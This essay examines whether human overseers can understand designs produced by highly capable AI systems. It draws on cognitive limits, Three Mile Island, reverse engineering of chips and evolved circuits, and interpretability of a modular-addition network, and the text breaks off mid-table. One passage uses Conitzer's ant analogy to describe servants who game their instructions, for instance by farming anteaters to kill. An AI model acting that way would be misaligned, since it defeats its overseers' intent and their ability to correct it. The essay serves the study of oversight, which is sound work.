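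Neural networks can tell from a photograph of the retina whether a patient is male or female, which eye doctors could not do and had not known was possible. Delavari and colleagues (2023) studied what such a network responded to, came up with 14 hypotheses, and confirmed five of them on fresh images, including that the blood vessels in male eyes were longer and branched more. They then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance before the training and significantly better afterwards. So the doctors could learn a distinction that had seemed beyond humans but that nobody had taught them. However, it was a visual difference with a fairly short description, and some of an AI system's concepts may not have one.

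*Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension* discusses "impossible languages", whose rules the human brain doesn't handle as language. For example, a rule might put the word "not" after the third word of every sentence. In a 2003 experiment by Musso, Moro and colleagues, German speakers learned both real rules from foreign languages and impossible ones. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, rose as they learned the real rules but not the impossible ones. They still learned the impossible rules, presumably by treating them as puzzles. A specialised part of the mind can therefore have firm limits without preventing a person from learning the same thing another way.

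### Chimpanzees

The comparison with chimpanzees is an appealing argument that some ideas are beyond human understanding. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, yet no amount of teaching will get one to understand the theory of relativity. If a fairly small biological difference can put all of physics beyond them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our own brains had evolved just far enough to understand everything. Humans have also existed for only a short time, which makes it less likely that our minds are close to the best possible.

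The philosopher Magnus Vinding thinks the comparison is misleading. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), he argues that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and in improving on the previous generation's technology. Both are steps from zero to one, which a species can take only once. After it has some physics, for example, it can get better at physics but can't repeat that first step.

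Vinding adds that much of the gap doesn't come from individual brains. Early humans presumably had about the same ability to learn mathematics as people today, but nobody around them could teach it. Boudry and colleagues make a similar point by imagining alien anthropologists who visited the earth 40,000 years ago and who might have concluded that a species with brains adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space. Humans now understand it, though their biology has barely changed since then.

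The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. The writer Ramez Naam applies the idea to a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star. Naam says he could use physics to work out how much it could compute and game theory to describe how its programs would compete.

Hanson and Naam show that we could say many true things about a much more capable mind. A chimpanzee can't do that, so comparing us to chimpanzees does exaggerate the gap. But they don't show that we could follow such a mind's reasons, which is what an overseer needs most. Somebody could know how much a Matrioshka brain computes per second, and how long its messages take to reach the next star, without being able to tell whether its plan for the electricity grid is any good.

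It is also hard to know whether there was only one such threshold. A chimpanzee cannot notice that it lacks abstract thought. If there were a second threshold above us, we might be in the same position, or, like McGinn's puzzled mind, we might notice only that certain problems never get easier. Vinding's argument does mean that people who use the comparison need to say what the second step might consist of. So far they mostly can't, but we would expect this whether or not the step exists.

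### Ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve them, and asks what the ants could tell the humans to do. The ants can only give instructions in terms of their own concepts, such as food, bridges and predators.

Each version of the arrangement goes wrong. In the first, humans faithfully build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so they cannot help when the ants start dying. In another, the humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms to kill more. Conitzer then tries limiting humans to actions the ants can recognise. When a fungus strikes, the humans may lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In the last version, a council of humans debates what ants would want if they understood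 physics, and someone builds spaceships for the ants as a result.

Conitzer's ants can't understand anteater farms even after the event, so his story assumes something like closure. But the problem with instructions doesn't depend on closure. The inventors of chlorofluorocarbons could have followed an explanation of ozone damage, but nobody in 1930 would have thought to write "must not damage the ozone layer" into a specification for a refrigerant. A more capable designer has more options, and we write our rules with the options we already know about in mind. Understanding a new option after someone points it out doesn't help much if the AI system has already acted on it.

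Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap between AI and us will never be as large as the gap between us and ants. Even a superintelligent system might understand each topic only about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, and takes our lasting trouble with quantum physics as some evidence against it. Vlerick and Boudry would reply that we have trouble with quantum physics mostly because we find it unintuitive.

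### Possible in principle, too long in practice

Perhaps no idea is beyond humans in principle, but many take more memory, attention or time than anyone has. Boudry and colleagues compare this to walking into a swamp rather than a wall. Each step takes more effort than the last, but there is no particular point at which going further becomes impossible.

The tightest of these limits is working memory, which is how much a person can keep in mind and use at once. Psychologists measure it in chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone treats as one because they already know it. George Miller estimated the limit at about seven chunks in 1956, and Nelson Cowan lowered it to about four in 2001, after setting aside experiments in which people could rehearse or regroup the items. The digits 106619141789 are twelve chunks to a small child but three to someone who knows the dates of the Norman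 Conquest, the First World War and the French Revolution.

Practice can extend chunking a long way. In 1980 Ericsson, Chase and Faloon described a student who began with an ordinary memory span of seven digits. A keen runner, he learned to group digits into running times, so that 3492 became a very good time for the mile. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79 digits, but when the researchers switched to consonants, his span was about six. He had built a stock of chunks for digits without enlarging his working memory.

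Experts in any subject have a similar stock of chunks, which takes years of training to build. An overseer who is an expert in power grids may have very few chunks that suit the way an AI system analyzes power grids.

Writing things down also helps. Riegler (1998) argues in *The end of science* that computers let science carry on with "externalized deductions", chains of reasoning that don't have to fit into short-term memory. But to follow the reasoning, a person still has to hold each step in mind. That is easier when an explanation divides into small steps than when many things matter at once. In 2005 Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others. People got slower and less accurate when the number of variables went from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance, even though they could see the whole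 graph on the page.

Suppose an AI system writes its explanation to suit human readers. Each page makes one claim and supports it with four others. Each of those four gets its own page with four more, and so on down to claims the reader already accepts. A fast reader can read a page in a minute or two, but checking that four claims support a fifth takes longer, perhaps five minutes. With d levels below the first page, the explanation has (4^(d+1) − 1)/3 pages.

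| Levels below the first page | Pages | Reading time, at 2,000 working hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85 | 7 hours |
| 5 | 1,365 | 114 hours |
| 8 | 87,381 | 3.6 years |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 58 years |
| 12 | 22,369,621 | 932 years |

No page in the twelve-level explanation is harder than a page in the three-level one, so Deutsch could truthfully say that nothing in it is beyond us. The difficulty is its length, and reading twice as fast would let the reader cover only half a level more. Formal proofs can also be too long to read. At ten seconds a line, a proof of 17 million lines would take more than 23 working years.

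Real explanations are usually much shorter than this because they reuse ideas. Once a reader knows that a liquid's boiling point depends on pressure, they can apply it to both coils of an air conditioner and to a pressure cooker. If reuse limited each level to 100 new pages, the twelve-level explanation would shrink to 985 pages, or about two weeks' reading. A good theory is largely a way of shortening explanations like this. Much therefore depends on whether a capable AI system's designs are based on reusable ideas or work because of a huge number of separate adjustments, each with its own reason. Nobody knows which to expect, and it probably varies a lot from one artefact to another.

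The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that differences in how much computation problems require can be large enough to matter philosophically. Computer scientists call the amount of computation polynomial if it grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n², and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. Aaronson compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible 400-page book. Both are finite, but treating them as basically the same would be silly.

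If a machine has 60 parts that interact only in pairs, there are 1,770 interactions to consider, and a person who spent a minute on each could finish in a week. If any group of parts might behave in its own way, there are about 10¹⁸ groups to consider, and the same person would need nearly ten trillion working years. Someone a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more parts in the same time. Deutsch's claim that we are limited only by speed and memory covers both the task that takes a week and the one that takes trillions of years.

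The exponential case is less worrying than it looks, because exponential growth limits the AI system too. If it designed the machine in an afternoon, it can't have considered 10¹⁸ groups either. It must have used some shortcut, which it might be able to explain. But the work doesn't have to grow exponentially to be too much for a person. An AI system could do the equivalent of ten thousand years of human work on a design, and nobody would live long enough to retrace it.

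### Eight weeks to decide

Suppose a panel has eight weeks, or about 320 working hours per member, to decide whether to adopt an AI system's plan for rebuilding the electricity grid. If Deutsch is right that humans can understand anything, it doesn't follow that the panel will understand the plan in that time. Members who are still confused at the end would need more time, teaching or hardware, so they should ask for a later deadline, and postpone the plan if they can't get one.

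If McGinn or Chomsky is right, more time may not help. After eight weeks, the panel could hardly tell an idea humans can never grasp from one that takes three years to learn. It would have to fall back on verifying properties it can state in its own terms, such as whether the grid stays up when any one power station fails, and reject the plan if verifying those properties wasn't enough.

Conitzer's ants illustrate the risk of relying on such a list of properties, because the plan may do something nobody thought to prohibit. That is a reason to try the plan in one region first and keep the old equipment.

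If length is the real limit, the panel can ask how long an explanation is before reading it. It could also insist on a plan whose explanation it has time to read, even if a better plan exists. The panel could lose a lot by doing so, as the ants did when their protectors weren't allowed to make the antifungal. In the reading-time example, a single member could finish five levels in 320 hours but not six. Twelve members who divided the pages could finish seven, provided each could rely on what the other eleven had read.

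## Understanding divided among many people

A panel that divides up its reading does what engineers already do. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no single person understands them all, yet airlines have flown it since 1970. IEEE Spectrum's *Who Can Hold 2 Billion Transistors in His Head at Once* describes a young engineer who had designed a chip with more than 2 billion transistors. When asked how anyone could do that, he shrugged. He had a large stock of cells, which are small circuits that other people had designed, and software that applied rules other engineers had learned over many years. Programmers who use his chip take it for granted, much as he does the cells.

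They can do this because each part has an interface, a short list of the facts about it that people working on other parts need to know. The designers of a wing need to know an engine's weight, its thrust and where it attaches, but not the shape of its turbine blades. Regulators also divide the work when they certify an airliner. Specialists check each item on a long list of separate requirements, so nobody has to understand the whole aircraft. For example, the structure has to bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds.

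### How much work modules save

A machine with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might affect each other. With 10,000 parts there are 49,995,000 pairs, and someone who spent a minute on each would need more than 400 years of full-time work.

Now suppose the designers sort the parts into 100 modules of 100 parts each, and parts in different modules affect each other only through the modules' interfaces. A specialist in one module has to consider the 4,950 pairs of parts inside it and its interfaces with the 99 other modules, which takes about two weeks at a minute each. Together, the specialists consider 499,950 interactions, 1% of the original number.

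Real modules are rarely this separate. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

Simon's example is a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms are good insulators, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, then after a few hours each room has a single temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict what happens next.

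### Knowing things on trust

Modules let specialists ignore most of each other's work, but they still have to believe what the others tell them about it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs to find and measure 47 events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper.

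Hardwig reduces the situation to five people, illustrated here with the design of a wing. Ann has tested the alloy. Ben has measured the loads in flight. Carla takes Ann's word about the alloy and calculates the wing's strength. Dev takes Ben's and Carla's word and concludes that the wing will hold. Eve, who works for the regulator, takes Dev's word. Does anybody know that the wing will hold?

Hardwig thinks we must either say that it is known or deny that most modern science produces knowledge. If it is known, there are two possibilities. Dev and Eve may know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. Or the five of them may know it together though none of them knows it alone, so Dev can say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suggests that the second may be easier to accept because it preserves the idea that a knower must understand the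 claim and have the evidence for it.

Whether humans understand airliners depends largely on which reading is right. If people know things on trust, Eve knows that the wing will hold because others have verified it, but she doesn't understand the mechanism and can't say what would happen with a different alloy. If the group is what knows, humans can understand an airliner even though no single person does. The what-if test then applies to the group, so a question about a new alloy has to get from Ann to Carla to Dev before a correct answer comes back. A group whose members each know their part but never pass such questions on would fail the test.

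*Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* (2022) defends the group reading and allows the group's structure to include devices that store or process information. So Carla could be an AI system. If the group could pass the test only with her, it would be a stretch to say that *humans* understood the wing. If the group's job is to oversee Carla, it should take the test without her.

Lay people also need grounds for trusting an expert, and Hardwig points out that they can usually check one only by asking other experts. He adds that an expert's bias or bad faith matters more to lay people than to the expert's peers, who can detect it by testing the arguments. A panel with only one specialist for each part of a plan has no peers to test each specialist's arguments. It needs at least two for any part that matters, preferably two who don't work for the same company.

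### Technology that works without being understood

So far there has been some understanding to divide. In the wheel experiment there was very little, and the wheels improved anyway.

Derex and colleagues recruited 140 students in Lille and arranged half of them in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts. Each of the wheel's four weights could be set in 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible wheels. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each student judged ten pairs of wheels and could choose either wheel or "no difference".

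| | First student in the chain | Fifth student | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 | About 154 was the maximum |
| Average understanding score (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 | About 3.3 by guessing |

The other 70 students could also pass on a written theory. Of the 56 who inherited one, only six got a theory that covered both factors that mattered. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor and worse on questions about the other.

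Morin, quoted in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, objects that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students didn't move the weights at random, and they avoided arrangements that were bad in every way. Their scores were slightly better than guessing, which supports his objection. The sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, and a company with a research department would presumably learn more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that makers generally fail to understand what they make. But it does mean that a working technology isn't proof that any person or group understands it.

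### Three Mile Island

The sociologist Charles Perrow uses the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 as his main example of how divided understanding fails. He tells most of the story in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981).

In this kind of plant, water under high pressure carries heat from the reactor core to steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer controls the pressure, and a relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.

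The trouble probably began in the equipment that purifies the water for the steam generators, where a faulty valve let water in. The generators lost their normal water supply. Backup pumps started, but two valves blocked the flow because somebody had closed them for a routine test and not reopened them. The reactor's pressure rose and the relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and the reactor's cooling water began to escape.

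An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but it suggested that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, and the level in the pressurizer rose. The reading was misleading because steam was forming in the core, but it seemed to mean that there was plenty of water, and no instrument measured the water level in the core directly. The operators had learned not to let the pressurizer fill up, since this can damage the plant, so they cut back the emergency water, and more than half of the core melted.

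Other people already knew almost all of this. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only about 9% capacity, and they found the open valve before the core was damaged. Kelley, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and wrote a memo suggesting that the company warn its other customers. The memo went to the customer service division, which worried more about filling the pressurizer, because that shuts a plant down for a long time. Months later an engineer asked Karrasch, who worked in the division, about it at the water cooler and got an offhand reply that seemed to mean there was no problem. The engineer couldn't tell which problem Karrasch meant, and let the matter drop.

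Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had separately worked out on paper that operators might make this mistake. His report reached the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November 1977 and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Two months before the accident, the company replied that it had already considered these matters.

If groups can know things, the American nuclear industry arguably knew beforehand how this accident would happen, even though the people in the control room didn't.

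### Why the parts' specialists missed it

Perrow argues in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that accidents like this are inevitable in systems with two features. One is complex interaction, meaning failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody anticipated. The other is tight coupling, meaning one part's failure spreads quickly and leaves little time or slack to deal with it. A nuclear plant has both features, whereas a dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually stand in for an absent teacher.

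He counts four failures at Three Mile Island and says the operators could have handled any one of them easily. Combinations of failures are hard to prepare for because there are so many. An operator told investigators that the plant had one or two thousand valves. Even 1,000 valves make 499,500 pairs and about 41 billion sets of four. Dividing the plant among specialists doesn't help if the dangerous set includes one valve from each specialist's area.

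Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, blames management instead, especially its failure to pass on information. The memos support this view. Michelson predicted the operators' mistake at a desk, so the interaction was not beyond human understanding. Perrow replies that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of possible safety problems a year, and nobody had a reasonable way to analyze them. Even the correct lesson was hard to apply. Babcock & Wilcox quickly sent out the new instructions after the accident, but following them proved dangerous at another plant, and the industry went back to something closer to the old ones.

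"Inevitable" accidents can also be rare. Perrow puts aircraft in the same category as nuclear plants, yet airliners seldom crash. He says the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl were not system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Perrow and Hopkins disagree about whether better management could have prevented Three Mile Island, but on either account, having an expert on every part is not enough. Somebody has to be responsible for how the parts interact and have the authority to interrupt the people who run them.

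### Designs without modules

Three Mile Island had parts that a person could name and study, but some artefacts may not divide into such parts, especially circuits and neural networks produced by automatic search.

Simon argues that complex things which arise from simple ones, including living things, will mostly be made of stable subassemblies, or modules. He imagines two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten pieces, while Tempus builds each watch in one go, and it falls apart if he has to put it down. If there is a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time they add a piece, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

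But without interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because he makes 1,000 additions per watch and Hora makes 1,110. A designer that can keep a whole design in memory and never loses its place would have less reason to work like Hora. It might still choose modules because they are easier to test, repair and reuse, and people can also ask it to use them.

Simon warns that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He wonders whether the world looks modular partly because we fail to notice things that aren't.

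### Technology that is already too complicated

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argues in his 2016 book *Overcomplicated* that much of our technology is already too complex for anyone, including its makers, to fully understand. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Rise of the Kluges*, this happens because people add features and layers to an existing system, connect it to other systems, and then add more code for rare cases. The result is a kluge, a clumsy accumulation that works. Arbesman recommends that we no longer aim for a complete understanding of such systems.

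Low (2016), for example, describes how United Airlines had to halt flights because of "automation issues" and again a month later because of a router. Fixing the first fault didn't prevent the second outage. This is decent evidence that the airline didn't understand its systems as a whole, though its engineers evidently understood each fault well enough to repair it. Arbesman says that understanding isn't all or nothing. If his thesis is only that no individual understands a large system completely, it is hardly controversial, and people have lived with such systems for decades. It would be more worrying if no group could answer important what-if questions.

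One reply is that overseers don't need to understand everything, only the parts that bear on safety. An electrician can know that a fuse will cut off a faulty toaster without knowing anything about toasters. *The Kollected Kode Vicious*, by a pseudonymous software columnist, argues instead that people have to understand a system as a whole to know its limits of safe operation, so anything safety-critical should be simple. A car's designers can save money by sending all the control signals over one pair of wires instead of ten, but then they have to worry about what happens when the signals compete.

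Three Mile Island is a problem for the reply too. The accident probably started in the water-purifying equipment, which few people would have put on a short list of parts that affect nuclear safety. Overseers can't safely draw up such a list unless something keeps the other parts from interfering with the ones on it. The fuse meets this condition because it cuts the current whatever has gone wrong inside the toaster.

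So the panel judging a new electricity grid could insist on a plan that divides the country into regions that can each disconnect from the rest and keep running. This would probably sacrifice some efficiency. Perrow mentions that Canada's reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient. The panel would also have to check that the regions were as separate in reality as in the drawings. In Simon's building, somebody could heat one room and watch the thermometers in the others. On the grid, engineers could cut off one region on a mild night and see whether the lights flickered anywhere else.

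## Working out how an artefact works without its designer

Engineers who cut off one region of a grid to see what happens elsewhere are doing a small piece of reverse engineering, which means working out how an artefact works by studying the artefact itself. People resort to it when the designer is dead, unwilling to talk or not to be trusted. The full procedure has five steps, though in practice people jump back and forth between them:

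1. Observe what goes in and what comes out.
2. Identify the parts and how they connect.
3. Intervene: remove, block or change a part and see what happens.
4. Propose a mechanism that would explain the results.
5. Use the mechanism to predict something nobody has observed yet, and check.

The last step is the what-if test for understanding. Someone who has done only the first three steps has a list of facts about the artefact but may not know how it would behave in new circumstances.

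### A machine from a shipwreck

The Antikythera mechanism is an ancient Greek machine of bronze gears that showed the positions of the Sun and Moon and predicted eclipses. It was lost in a shipwreck around 60 BC and found in 1901. *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021) reports that only a third of it survives, in 82 fragments that contain 30 corroded gears. Rehm sketched a planetary display for it in 1905–06, but with so little data he got the mechanics completely wrong. In 2005 researchers X-rayed the fragments in three dimensions and found thousands of hidden characters of text, including part of a user manual. Using this evidence, they worked out how the back of the machine worked, about a century after the mechanism was found.

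Gears suit this kind of work because the number of teeth limits what a gear could have been for. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus repeats its cycle of positions relative to the Sun about 5 times in 8 years, or more accurately 720 times in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so a machine using the better figure would need a wheel with 1,151 teeth. In 2016 researchers found the number 462 in the X-rayed text about Venus, and this number fits a period of 289 cycles in 462 years. The ratio is almost exactly the same, and small wheels can produce it because 289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11. One surviving gear has 63 teeth (3 × 3 × 7), and Freeth and colleagues argue from the shared factors and its odd fittings that it drove the Venus display.

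Their model of the whole machine has 69 gears, 34 of them at the front, where very little survives. They have no direct evidence for the gears that drove Mars, Jupiter or Saturn, and they added a pointer for predicting eclipses mainly because it suited the designer's apparent ambitions. They don't claim the model is a replica.

Researchers still disagree about simpler things, such as how many holes a broken ring under the calendar dial had. A ring with 365 holes would represent the Egyptian calendar, and one with 354 a lunar year. *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism* (2024) finds 354 holes about 229 times more probable than 360, and vastly more probable than 365. *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025) nevertheless assumes 365. It also puts the start of the machine's calendar in 178 BC, while *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient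 Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* argues for 205 BC.

It isn't certain that the Antikythera mechanism worked. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) simulated its gears with the manufacturing errors that another researcher had measured in the fragments. The simulated machine was likely to jam before its Sun pointer had advanced by four months. Szigety and Arenas suspect the measurements are inaccurate, since it would be strange to build such a complicated machine if it didn't work.

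The people studying the Antikythera mechanism know far more astronomy and engineering than its makers did. They still needed a century, mainly because most of the machine is missing and nobody can turn its handle. Overseers of an artefact designed by an AI system would probably have all of it and be able to run it, but they might know less than its designer.

### A chip with nothing missing

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried reverse engineering with perfect access to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the chip's packaging in hot acid, photographed the circuit under a microscope and traced its wiring. In the resulting simulation, Jonas and Kording could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment and break any of them. Neuroscientists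 can't do this with a brain, but many hope they would understand it if they could. So Jonas and Kording applied neuroscientists' standard methods to the chip as it started up *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, running each for ten seconds with nobody playing.

Unlike a brain, the chip is already understood, so researchers can check their results against how it actually works. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An instruction might be to add two numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuits that add are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

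To imitate studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Doing this to any of 1,560 transistors stopped every game from drawing it, while doing it to any of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for exactly one game. A careless researcher could have concluded that some of these were specific to *Donkey Kong*, when they actually do simple jobs, such as part of an addition.

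They also looked for patterns in the chip's normal activity:

- Some transistors switched more often after a pixel of a certain brightness. None of the five they show has any direct role in setting the brightness.
- Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were barely correlated, as if each worked independently. But assuming independence gave very bad predictions of how many would switch together.
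- Average activity in patches of the chip had rhythms much like those in brains. On the chip, they are by-products of the computation.
- One test asked whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- They boiled all the activity down to six patterns over time. Some of these closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory.

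The last result is a real discovery, since the clock is important. But someone can know that a chip has a clock without knowing that the chip follows instructions.

Jonas and Kording say they would have done better if they had known to look for adders. In binary, 1 + 1 is written 10, so a circuit that adds two binary digits needs one output that is on when exactly one input is on, and another, for the carry, that is on only when both are. A researcher who knows this can try all four combinations of inputs and look for wires that behave this way. Without the concept, the researcher would have little reason to pick those wires out of a very large recording. The concept of a stored program would have helped even more. The same chip runs all three games with different instructions in memory, so looking for the difference between the games in the transistors was bound to disappoint.

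The researchers also had no experiment that isolated a single operation. If the chip had repeated one operation, such as an addition, breaking a transistor would have shown whether that operation needed it. During a game, the chip does too many things at once for the same test to show which of them need the transistor.

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist tests a hundred computers with hammer damage in various places and learns that the video card is necessary for video. Real neuroscientists also have theories to test, so Jonas and Kording's experiment is a little unfair to them. It shows that certain methods fail when people use them without a theory of what they are looking at, not that the chip can't be reverse engineered. Engineers, who know what a chip is, have reverse engineered many. But the experiment is still a serious problem for anyone who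 expects overseers to understand an AI system's design simply because they can inspect every part of it.

### Designs that no human drew

The people who designed the 6502 divided it into modules, so there was a clear structure to find. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that nobody designed. It had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. Thompson made 100 cells available on a chip that a computer can rewire. Each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, but the tones repeat only every millisecond or tenth of a millisecond. The circuit had no clock to time them with, and many people thought the task was impossible.

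A computer generated 50 random wirings and tested each on the real chip. Better wirings had more offspring, with random changes, in the next generation of 50. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit worked perfectly.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced the wires and ruled out every cell with no path to the output. Then he froze cells at constant values to see which ones the circuit could do without. It needed only 32 of them, but these included a few that he had ruled out. Freezing one of those severely damaged the performance, although its output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson suspected that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram.

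So Thompson knew which cells mattered, and that the circuit had to be using the physical properties of its components to keep time. He could not say how it told the two tones apart. But he knew that temperature might cause trouble, because those properties change with it. The circuit worked over the 10°C range in which it had evolved. When he put a light bulb near the chip, or opened the laboratory windows on a cold evening, the output began to flicker. He also moved the design to another part of the same chip, and its score dropped by about 7%. Somebody who had tested only the two tones at room temperature would have approved the circuit without discovering these problems.

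Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used AI to design wireless chips. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks. The structures that handle radio waves, such as antennas and signal splitters, look like random shapes. Princeton University (2025) says the layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips. Sengupta says in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

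The claim that humans cannot understand the chips is probably too strong. The shapes obey the ordinary laws of electromagnetism, so engineers can calculate what any one of them will do, and the group has made several of the chips and measured their performance. But they can't explain why a given shape works better than a more regular one. Kooijman and colleagues were in much the same position with the bicycle. They could calculate its stability but not simply explain it. Somebody would have to make a long and serious attempt to understand the chips before concluding that humans can't.

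Physicists have tried this with gravitational-wave detectors. The LIGO detectors send laser beams down two 4-kilometre arms and measure changes in the arms' lengths that are smaller than a proton. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) used a program called Urania to search for better layouts. Urania starts with a large grid of mirrors, lasers and beam splitters and adjusts their settings to improve the detector's simulated sensitivity. It found about 50 designs that beat LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector, even after the researchers had tuned Voyager for the same task. For signals from merged neutron stars, the best design was up to 5.3 times as sensitive.

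Adhikari says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that people couldn't comprehend the AI's first designs, which "looked like alien things or AI things". His team removed every component that made no difference and spent months studying what remained. One design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the detector. The team realised that the ring probably reduced quantum noise, using a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried. Like the researcher looking for an adder, they could explain what they found because they already knew the concept behind it.

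A design for detecting supernovae contains mirrors that weigh only 10 grams, so the light moves them. Krenn and colleagues thought this motion amplified the signal. They checked by simulating infinitely heavy mirrors, which light can't move, and found that the 10-gram mirrors made the signal about a thousand times stronger while adding little noise. In the neutron-star design, which they call the least intuitive of the three they explain in detail, they gave up half the sensitivity for a simpler layout. For most of the other designs, they report simulated performance but give no full explanation.

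Simulated performance is only as reliable as the simulation. When the program scored designs at too few frequencies, it produced detectors that were sensitive at those frequencies and useless between them. The simplified designs also had far too much thermal noise, so the researchers had to rework them with longer distances between mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists several problems that the search still leaves out, including noise from suspending the mirrors and keeping them aligned.

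Krenn's earlier software produced a strange design for a simpler way to entangle particles that have never interacted. Krenn was convinced that it must be wrong, but a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in 2024 a team in China built it and found that it did. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn expect that physicists will need new interpretability tools to understand such designs.

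### A network that adds by turning a dial

AI models are the most important artefacts that nobody designed line by line. Engineers choose a model's general structure and its training data, and the training process then sets its weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Researchers have worked out what the weights do in one small network.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 = 2, because the hand passes 0 and carries on. The network had learned this for a clock with 113 hours. Its training examples covered only about 30% of the possible sums, but it also got the others right, so it must have had a method.

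The method treats addition as rotation. On a clock with seven hours, each hour is 360/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. They add up to 462.9°, and subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, which is the position of 2.

A network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, since it has no hand to turn. It can then find the cosine of the total using the rule cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. For 5 + 4, this is (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar rule gives the sine.

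Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score: the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1 because the angle is zero. On the seven-hour clock the closest wrong answer scores 0.62, but on a 113-hour clock it would score 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore does the calculation several times, with hands that move at different speeds, and adds up the scores. With three speeds on the seven-hour clock, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

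| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
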